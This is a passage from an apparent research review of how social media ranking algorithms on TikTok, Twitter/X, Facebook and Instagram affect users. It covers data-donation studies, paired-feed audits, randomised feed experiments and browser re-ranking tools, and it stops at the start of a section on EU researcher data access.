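Viewing histories don't show whether people are glad they watched, so some researchers link them to surveys. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) asked 1,590 TikTok users six questions adapted from a Facebook addiction scale, on topics such as withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down and conflict with other parts of life. They classed 27% of the sample as "highly likely addicted", which is not a clinical diagnosis. People were put in this group if they scored at least 3 out of 5 on four or more questions,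 or if they agreed that they were addicted.

The researchers then analysed the viewing histories of 107 of these people. Donors who were highly likely to be addicted watched for an average of 1 hour 27 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes for those least likely to be addicted. Both groups had sessions of about the same length, between eight and nine minutes, but the first group came back every four to five hours rather than every nine. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of videos they finished or liked, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 107.

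A model trained mainly on these usage patterns identified only 46% of the donors who were highly likely to be addicted, and a third of the people it flagged were not in that group. Yang and colleagues point out that addiction depends on the harm a habit causes rather than the time it takes, and a viewing history may not show that harm.

### Who donates?

Of the 1,590 people in Yang and colleagues' survey, 430 signed up to donate their data, but many never did. The researchers also excluded 48 people whose histories covered fewer than 90 days of use and 32 whose files were in the wrong format. That left 107 people, or 7% of those surveyed.

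Such losses are common. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked more than 900 German Facebook users to donate. About 80% were willing, but only about a third of them succeeded. When researchers ask for data at the end of a survey, typically no more than 25% of people donate, according to Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Can't get enough data?*

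Losing many people does not bias a study if those who remain are typical. In Yang's study they were not entirely typical: the highly likely addicted made up 27% of the people surveyed but 36% of the donors. Because this group watches more, it pulls up the donors' average viewing time, which was about 67 minutes a day. The survey makes it possible to correct for this by giving each of the three addiction groups its proper weight:

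(436 × 87 + 487 × 62 + 667 × 50) ÷ 1,590 ≈ 64 minutes

The survey covered 436, 487 and 667 people in the three groups, and the donors in those groups watched an average of 87, 62 and 50 minutes, respectively.

The correction is small, but it assumes that donors watch as much as non-donors in the same group. If non-donors watch 20 minutes less, the true average would be about 45 minutes, and weighting by addiction group could not reveal the error. The 90-day rule excluded occasional users, which gives some reason to suspect such a gap. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk, mentions that researchers often know little about the people who don't take part.

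Payment can also change who donates. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their advertisements at people in the US, but 52% of their donors were from Africa, perhaps because the payments were worth more there. In *SILC* (2026), which paid $15 per donation, 60% of the 100 TikTok donors were aged 18 to 24. The median donated history contained 46,600 different videos, far more than a test account usually collects, but having more videos per person doesn't make the donors representative.

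Donors can consent only for themselves, but their records also contain other people's messages, comments and names. Private messages are fairly simple to delete from an export but much harder to remove from millions of screenshots. The GESIS extension keeps a list of sensitive websites, such as webmail sites, and records the site's name but not the page. By default, it copies pages from any other site.

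Some donation tools let people inspect their data and delete parts of it before donating, as in *Meaningful informed consent?* (Groot Kormelink, Houwing and colleagues, 2025). This protects donors, but they may delete records that embarrass them, such as videos about self-harm or extreme dieting, which may be what an auditor is looking for.

### What users sought and what the system supplied

Even a complete record from a typical user would not show whether the feed followed her interests or changed them. Suppose that dieting videos rise from 10% to 30% of a user's TikTok history over two months, and that the share of them she watches to the end rises from 40% to 60%. She may have decided to lose weight, and TikTok may have responded to her interest. Or TikTok may have shown her more dieting videos because similar users watched them, and her interest may have grown as she saw more. Her viewing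 history could look the same in both cases.

The order in which her feed and her viewing changed does not show whether TikTok gave her the interest or responded to it. If the feed changed first, it could have been responding to a diet plan she bought elsewhere. The exports that Karnam and colleagues examined show that TikTok and Instagram also receive data about what people do on other websites and apps. If her viewing changed first, recommendations from before the export began may have given her the interest.

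The same problem affects comparisons between people. Donors who were highly likely to be addicted returned to TikTok more often, but people prone to compulsive use might do the same with any app. Their records don't show how they would have behaved under a different ranking. Mozilla avoided this problem by assigning its feedback buttons at random, but ordinary data donation has no random assignment.

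Researchers can get closer to an answer by recording two feeds for the same person at the same moment, because a change in the person's mood or interests can't then explain a difference between the feeds. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an earlier survey that simultaneously captured the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of each of 806 US users in February 2023.

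Among 376 of these users, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. Other right-leaning accounts also gained visibility in the algorithmic feed, whichever party the user supported. But this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Musk had replied to it or shared its posts. This suggests that the ranking may have promoted accounts because their posts were agitating or Musk had engaged with them, rather than because of their political leaning.

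Comparing the paired feeds still doesn't fully separate the system's influence from the users'. Twitter's ranking had learned from users' past behavior, so their preferences contributed to the difference between the feeds. Efstratiou and colleagues therefore present their work as a description of what users saw, not as a strict measurement of what the algorithm caused.

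## Do users value what the ranking picks for them?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected the paired Twitter feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues analysed and asked the users whether they wanted to see each tweet. They collected these answers because comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one doesn't show whether users want what the ranking picks. If the algorithmic feed contains more angry tweets, the user may simply prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow. Nobody can follow only a person's angry tweets, so in that case the ranking would help the user by selecting them.

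The researchers preregistered the audit, meaning that they published their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected the data.

### Two feeds in mixed order

In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users took part through a website that pays people for online tasks. They used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the top ten tweets from their Twitter homepage, while an overlay hid the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed, leaving out advertisements and private tweets.

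On average, two or three tweets appeared in both feeds, which left about 18 to rate. Participants saw them in random order, so they could not easily tell which feed a tweet came from. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning, whether it expressed hostility towards the left or the right, and how it made them feel about each side. They also said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, answering yes, no or indifferent. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part up to four times, and 1,730 completed surveys passed the attention checks.

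The researchers averaged each person's ratings within each feed, then compared the feeds:

effect = (average in the algorithmic feed − average in the chronological feed) ÷ standard deviation of users' averages in the chronological feed

The effect on anger was +0.47 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a point on the survey's scale from 0 (not at all angry) to 4 (extremely angry). Most tweets express no anger, so a small rise in the average can reflect many more angry tweets. The preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), which has the same title, gives the full distribution of answers, making the effects easier to interpret.

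| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets expressing any anger | +0.47 | 18% | 26% |
| Tweets expressing hostility to the reader's or the other side | +0.24 | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Political tweets that made readers feel worse about the other side | −0.17 | 34% | 38% |
| Tweets the reader wanted | +0.06 | 63% | 65% |
| Political tweets the reader wanted | −0.18 | 60% | 56% |

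The researchers call the hostility in the second row out-group animosity. The effects use the full rating scales, so they don't follow directly from the percentages. The −0.17 includes non-political tweets, which are counted as having no effect on the reader's feelings about the other side.

Platforms test their rankings for whether users come back, so the researchers predicted that the algorithmic feed would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

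### Did users want those tweets?

Across all tweets, users slightly preferred what the algorithm picked, which is a weak result for a system built to personalise, though not a failure. For political tweets the result reversed, and the share that users did not want rose from 16% in the chronological feed to 22% in the algorithmic one. Users still wanted more than half of the political tweets the algorithm chose.

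Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. The ranking was therefore an improvement by revealed preference, but by users' stated preferences it was barely better overall and worse on politics. What users said they preferred is more direct evidence of a departure from their wishes than a test account can give.

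Some users may have rejected political tweets because they came from strangers or expressed opposing views, rather than because they were angry. In the algorithmic feed, 43% of the tweets users saw came from accounts they did not follow, compared with 31% in the chronological feed, where such tweets could appear because a followed account had shared them. For left-leaning users, right-leaning tweets made up 16% of the political tweets in the algorithmic feed and 8% in the chronological one.

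### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet a score of 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. This third feed, the stated-preference timeline, contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. The analysis was exploratory and not preregistered.

The new feed contained much less anger than Twitter's. Anger was 0.11 standard deviations higher than in the chronological feed, compared with 0.47 for Twitter's ranking, and out-group animosity was about 0.05 higher, compared with 0.24. Readers' happiness was 0.44 higher, compared with 0.12. The scoring rule did not use anger, so the drop in anger is informative. Users were also more satisfied with the new feed, but this is uninformative because the researchers had selected its tweets for user satisfaction.

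A possible drawback of the calmer feed is that nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other side. The new feed also didn't differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side.

The researchers tested a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, but it did so by adding a goal that users had not asked for.

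Neither feed shows what a platform could achieve by ranking on stated preference. Users wanted roughly 63% of the 18 or so tweets they rated, or about 11. For a typical user, the rule therefore mostly removed a few unwanted tweets and picked ten of the rest at random. About half of the rated tweets had come from Twitter's engagement-based ranking. A platform could choose from thousands of posts, perhaps including civil ones from political opponents that users would welcome.

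Some researchers have tried ranking by users' broader values instead. In the method from *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels the values each post expresses, such as caring or tradition, and the user decides how much weight each value gets. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, has acknowledged that such feeds might do little more than echo personal tastes, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

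### What the audit supports about Twitter in 2023

The audit tested everything that decided which ten tweets came first, including the choice of candidates and any manual adjustments. Such adjustments may have increased Elon Musk's visibility. His tweets appeared 1,387 times in the 1,730 algorithmic feeds of ten tweets each, or about one tweet in twelve, and 151 times in the chronological feeds. The news site Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had deployed code to boost his posts, but Musk denied it. If the report was right, some of the differences between the feeds came from that code and not from predicted engagement.

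The participants also differed from typical Twitter users. About 77% leaned left, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The main effects on hostility and on feelings about the other side held separately for left- and right-leaning participants, which makes the political imbalance less worrying.

Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one may understate the ranking's long-run effect. If people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, or write angrier tweets because these reach more readers, the chronological feed will also become angrier. But a bad reaction to one tweet may fade within minutes, so the audit can't show whether weeks of exposure change anyone's attitudes.

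### X in 2024 and after

X has rebuilt its ranking since Milli and colleagues' audit, so their percentages don't describe the present feed. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later audit, but it used a different standard. The researchers recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 and asked them about 19 basic human values, including caring, tradition and social security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts the users followed. They then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed, and correlated these with each user's own priorities. The correlation could range from −1, if the feed reversed the user's order of priorities, to 1, if it matched that order perfectly.

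Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking amplified correlated negatively with users' own values, at −0.15 on average. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A second, preregistered study again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

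Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to fit their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A user who argues with posts they dislike could therefore be shown more of them, and replying to those could bring still more.

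This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Epstein and colleagues could link only 961 likes, reposts and replies to values, from 149 people. About 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

It is also hard to infer what someone wants in a feed from their values. A person who cares deeply about nature may open X for football scores. Milli's participants judged actual tweets, and their answers are easier to interpret than a short list of values but more likely to change with a person's mood.

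X may have changed how its ranking treats replies, the part the researchers suspected. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to Epstein's study by confirming that the algorithm had once favoured replies and that angry replies had caused people to see more ragebait (posts designed to provoke). He said that X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported. His account supports the researchers' suspicion about replies, but outsiders would need a new audit to check the size of the improvement.

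No audit appears to have repeated Milli and colleagues' design on another platform. The nearest work replaces a platform's feed instead of auditing it. In *Compass* (2026), users of a video feed listed what they wanted to see more of and what to avoid. Compass showed them significantly more of what they had asked for than another experimental feed did, and they spent a larger share of their watch time on those videos. Part of that increase is automatic, because people can only watch what a feed shows them. Still, the result suggests that people watch at least some of the worthy videos they ask for.

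### How far can survey answers be trusted?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, because people may give answers that sound good or that they think a researcher wants to hear. Milli and colleagues' design partly removes this problem by comparing participants' answers about two feeds, so a tendency to say yes to almost everything affects both and cancels out.

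The bias doesn't cancel out if people give more idealised answers about some subjects than others. Someone may enjoy a cruel joke about a politician but be reluctant to ask for more. The order of the questions could have added to the bias, because participants apparently considered how angry and hostile each tweet was before saying whether they wanted similar ones. This may have made hostile tweets look worse, and the algorithmic feed had more of them. Asking the preference question first for a random half of participants would show how much the order matters.

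"Tweets like this" is also ambiguous. A no could refer to the author, the subject or the tone, just as a press of "Not interested" could. How researchers ask affects how useful the answers are. For *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview and others filled in a structured form. When the resulting feeds were compared with a baseline feed, people preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%. They preferred the form-based feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%, which was not a significant difference. An auditor who used the form might conclude that people don't much care whether a feed follows their wishes.

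*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were less likely to choose the second kind and enjoyed them less, but they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Which system a survey favours would therefore depend on whether it asked about enjoyment or time well spent.

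This weakens the complaint that stated preferences are only aspirational, since people in that experiment felt better off when a system acted on their aspirations. But a judgement made just after reading can't show whether a feed left someone better informed or more anxious a year later. Readers answer Milli's question before any such effects can appear, and someone who says no to every upsetting tweet about a war may later wish they had followed the war.

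### Using a platform more than one would like

Some researchers study how much people want to use the platform at all, rather than asking about individual posts. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 US adults, described in *Digital addiction* (2026). Participants installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily time limits, which took effect the following day.

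Setting a limit was optional, but 89% of that group set one, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with the control group. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which people who had no trouble stopping would have little reason to do.

Another part of the experiment tested whether app use is habit-forming. The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Using an app less had made it easier to keep using it less.

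Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is almost twice the reduction that the limits produced, so the estimate depends on the model as well as the measurements. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

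The 31% is an estimate of the gap between desired and actual use, which is Kleinberg and colleagues' rough measure of moreishness. But it applies to the whole product, not just the ranking. Notifications, messages from friends and boredom can all keep someone on a phone, and web browsers have no single feed that could explain their use. To find the ranking's share, researchers would have to offer the same limits to people whose feeds were ranked differently.

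People who overuse a product, for example by watching YouTube for an hour longer than planned, may still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across US users. Estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

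Regret seems to follow a similar pattern. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) covers 1,445 sessions on social media apps. Regret correlated more strongly with whether a session ran longer than intended (0.48) than with how long it lasted (0.20). Average regret was highest for YouTube and TikTok, and X was among the lowest. This doesn't contradict the audits of X, because a person may dislike some of the political posts and still not regret the visit.

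### Using a platform one wishes did not exist

Estimates of a platform's value usually assume that everyone else keeps using it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) show how much this assumption can matter. They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would want in return for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The answers could have real consequences, because the researchers might later offer participants money to deactivate their accounts.

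The average user wanted to be paid $55 to leave TikTok on their own and $47 to leave Instagram on their own. But the average user was willing to pay $24 to have the TikTok accounts of all participating students at their university deactivated, including their own, and $6 for the same on Instagram.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), the same researchers explain the reversal with a simple relation:

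value of using the platform while others do = value of the platform's existence − value of being left out while others use it

Compared with no student having TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when all students have it, and would be $79 worse off as the only one without it. Staying on TikTok while the others use it is therefore worth $55 to the average user. This can happen even if everyone is rational and has perfect self-control, so it is a different problem from the one Allcott and colleagues measured. Among users who wished the platforms would disappear, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

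The students' direct answers are less consistent. While 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without Instagram, only 33% of TikTok users said the same of TikTok, even though 60% of them had put a negative value on its presence at their university. Some people may want four weeks without an app but not want to abolish it. The sample may also exaggerate the discontent, since only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. But general hostility to technology can't explain the results, because only 5% wanted a world without map apps.

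Bursztyn and colleagues varied how many other students would be on the platform, not how it ranked posts. Instagram could trap students in the same way with a chronological feed if their friends' photos and party invitations were still there. A better ranking might make the trap worse by giving people more to miss. The results are a strong reason not to treat heavy use as proof that a platform benefits its users, but they can't show that its feed chooses the wrong posts. To test that, researchers have to change only the feed and keep everyone's friends on the platform.

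## What do experiments on real users add?

A randomised experiment can separate a feed's influence from its user's own interests, which donated records can't do. Researchers assign each person a feed at random, so large groups start out alike on average in mood, politics and everything else. A later difference between the groups most likely comes from the feed.

Outsiders can run such experiments in two ways. They can pay people to use a feed setting that the platform already offers, which tests the platform's ranking as a whole. Or they can ask people to install a browser extension that reorders the page before they see it, which can test a change in a single kind of content. Interest in both methods grew after academics ran a set of experiments with Meta.

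### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users from the default feeds of Facebook and Instagram to chronological ones. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not detectably change.

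Three other experiments in the same collaboration also found no detectable change in polarisation. One reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third, one removed reshared posts, and one, described in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements for six weeks. Meta has cited the chronological-feed study to support its position that Facebook does not polarise Americans, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

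In September 2024, *Science* published a letter challenging that study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. The study had not reported these changes. Its control group stayed on the algorithmic feed, so the baseline for judging the chronological feed changed partway through.

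The letter concentrates on misinformation. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Suppose the emergency changes caused all of that fall. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed about 59, and without the changes it would have shown more:

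changes in force throughout: 59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78, or 22% fewer than the chronological feed

changes in force from election day, for 51 of the 91 days: about 68, or 32% fewer

So even using the critics' figures, the usual ranking would probably have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, though by a smaller margin. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that the dates don't match exactly and that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

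Guess and colleagues had warned in the paper that comparing Facebook's usual feed with a different ranking system might have given different results. But that caveat doesn't address the letter's complaint that the usual feed itself had changed.

The letter didn't re-examine the finding on attitudes. If the emergency changes made the algorithmic feed calmer, they also made the two groups' feeds more alike, which would have made an effect on attitudes harder to detect. The result therefore holds for Facebook in the autumn of 2020 but may not hold in an ordinary month. Experiments run independently of the company can have the same problem, because a platform can change its ranking during any experiment without announcing it.

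### Paying people to switch feeds on X

X lets its users choose between the algorithmic For You tab and the chronological Following tab. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help in the summer of 2023. The polling firm YouGov recruited active US users and asked which tab they normally used. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for using their assigned tab and returning for a final survey, which 4,965 of them completed.

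About three quarters had been using For You, so the design contained two experiments. The 1,206 people who started on Following either stayed there or switched the algorithm on, and the 3,759 who started on For You either stayed there or switched it off.

The researchers couldn't force participants to keep to their assigned tab, but most apparently did. In the final survey, 85% said they had used it always or most of the time. Among participants who also ran a browser extension that recorded their setting, 89% were on their assigned tab. The researchers compared people by assigned tab, whether or not they used it, because people who ignore instructions may differ from those who follow them. When participants don't use their assigned tab, the groups' experiences become more similar, which tends to shrink the measured effect.

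The extension also saved the first 100 posts in each tab, which shows how the switch changed people's feeds. Posts in For You had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in Following. News organisations supplied 11% of the posts in For You and 27% in Following. Political activists supplied 27% in For You and 22% in Following, and entertainment accounts supplied 52% and 42%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of For You and 14.6% of Following, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. For You therefore tilted the mix to the right compared with Following, although it still showed this mostly Democratic-leaning sample nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The test with language-model agents on X also found a tilt to the right in late 2024.

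The table shows how people who switched differed from those who started on the same tab and stayed there, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
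| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The share who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable was 25.2% among those who switched the algorithm on and 19.6% among those who stayed on Following. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the effect could be trivial or quite large. To avoid relying on a few striking questions, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21).

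Switching the algorithm on didn't change which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt about their own party than about the other (affective polarisation). Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to establish this firmly.

### Why switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift

For You moved opinions to the right, but people who left it didn't move back. Gauthier and colleagues explain this by the accounts people follow. Those who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially conservative political activists, and those who switched it off didn't drop such accounts. The Following tab shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so activists whom the algorithm introduced can keep reaching that user without it.

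The researchers compared the Following tabs of people they had moved from the chronological feed to For You with those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 points higher for those who had been moved (interval 2.6 to 15.5). Seven weeks of the algorithm had changed their chronological feed as well, which is one reason that feed is not a neutral baseline.

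This could also explain the result on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues switched people who were already used to an algorithmic feed to a chronological one, and the algorithm may have helped them find some of the accounts they saw there. If so, the experiment measured the effect of leaving an algorithmic feed, which may be very different from the effect of starting to use one.

The evidence for this explanation is thinner than the evidence for the shift. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed, and only 599 people from all the groups ran the extension at the end. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but these users may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as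 wanting more control over what they see.

A simpler possibility is that people keep an opinion once they have formed it, whoever they follow. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. A longer experiment could return some of the new For You users to the chronological tab and hide the newly followed accounts from a random half of them. If only that half moved back towards their earlier views, the followed accounts would be the reason the other half didn't.

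### Re-ranking the page in the browser

The two tabs on X differ in many ways, so the experiment can't show which difference changed people's opinions. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a tool that changes only one thing. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

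The tool is a browser extension that intercepts the posts X sends when someone opens For You, passes them to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order. This takes about three seconds, and the researchers imposed the same delay on the control groups. On the server, a language model checks each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expresses at least four of them counts as hostile.

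The experiment took place in July and August 2024 with 1,256 US Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least some politics. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what they saw during three days of normal use. For the next week, the researchers ran two separate experiments, each with its own control group:

- In the first, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. Participants could still reach them by scrolling, but they saw 91% fewer than the control group.
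- In the second, the extension inserted extra hostile posts, and participants saw 23% more than the control group. The posts came from other participants' feeds.

Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with the control groups, people who had seen less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments had different participants, and their feelings shifted in opposite directions, as predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, two results this strong in the predicted directions would occur about once in 3,000 attempts.

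Participants probably didn't tailor their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X. Participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study, however, knew which tab they were using.

Piccardi and colleagues describe the shift as equivalent to about three years of rising polarisation in the US. The comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the national trend is well under one degree a year. They also took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded quickly. The changes in mood do seem to have been brief. Answers to the extension's in-feed questions about anger moved by about five points out of 100 in the expected directions, but the final survey showed no significant difference in emotions.

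### Six months and three platforms

In a later experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last as long as the re-ranking continues. They altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, randomly assigning 9,386 people to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives favoured posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from credible outlets. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, and the fifth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted would interest both sides.

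Across the five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. That is a small change for six months, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones.

The changes reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's ranking already kept people on the site for as long as possible, changes made for a different purpose should not have increased their time there. However, the increase was only about 19 seconds a day, and X may care more about time on phones, advertising revenue or something else. Stray and colleagues conclude only that one can't assume every change that benefits society will reduce engagement on a platform.

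### From an effect on people to a claim about the feed

Gauthier and colleagues measured the effect of a whole feed, including posts from strangers, the order of posts and the loss of much of the news. Piccardi and colleagues measured the effect of one kind of content, but their experiment doesn't show that X's ranking supplies more of it than another ranking would.

Combining these experiments with an audit of what the ranking amplifies doesn't give a consistent estimate of how the ranking affects users' feelings. In Milli and colleagues' audit, Twitter's algorithm raised the share of hostile tweets by about 3 percentage points. Piccardi's first experiment lowered the share of hostile posts by almost 10 points and warmed feelings by 2.1 degrees, so a 3-point rise should cool them by about 0.7 degrees. The second experiment raised the share by about 2.5 points and cooled feelings by 2.5 degrees,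 so the same 3-point rise should cool them by about 3 degrees. Gauthier and colleagues tested the whole feed directly and found no effect on affective polarisation.

The three studies may disagree because they cover different years and define hostility differently. Other parts of the feed could also offset the hostile posts, for example if more entertainment leaves less room for politics. Either way, showing that a ranking amplifies a kind of post, and that such posts affect people, doesn't measure the ranking's own effect on them.

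An experiment can show that a feed changes users' opinions without showing that anyone intended it to. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift on X may be a by-product of ranking for attention, because the most engaging political content at the time was more conservative. The large difference in likes between the two tabs fits his explanation, but a deliberate boost to conservative accounts could have had the same effect on users.

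Experiments on individuals also miss what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Writers who lost their audience for angry posts might write calmer ones, and users might pass on less hostility to their friends. Stray and colleagues expect such reactions to increase the benefits. That is plausible, but writers could also learn to satisfy the new ranking without becoming more constructive. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials suit outcomes that each person experiences separately, but are poorly suited to establishing the causes of society-wide outcomes such as polarisation.

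### When is a changed opinion a harm?

A feed can change someone's opinion without working against them, just as a good newspaper or a talk with a friend can. Someone who comes to care more about inflation after seven weeks on For You may have learnt something about the economy, or may have read many misleading posts about prices. Neither the survey nor a count of conservative posts can show which happened.

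Whether the For You feed served users well in the X experiment also depends on the standard used to judge it. By revealed preference, it served its new users well, because they used X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed. By the wellbeing standard, the switch made no detectable difference, since Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction. An auditor who objects that people saw far less news, or that more of them adopted the Kremlin's view of the war in Ukraine, is judging the feed by how well it informs people. That may be a good standard, but the auditor has to justify it separately, and some users open X mainly for entertainment.

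Lower polarisation can likewise be good for a country without being what users want from Facebook. In the six-month experiment, people with the altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on social media (by 0.038 standard deviations), and their wellbeing didn't measurably change. The ranking that added news was one of the two that most reduced polarisation and one of the two that most worsened people's experiences. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have upset people or displaced posts they valued.

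## What platform data does European law open to researchers?

Platforms run far larger experiments on their feeds than outsiders can, and they keep records of what each user saw. Researchers who could see the experiments' results and these records would rely less on volunteers, bots and browser extensions. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to some of this data.

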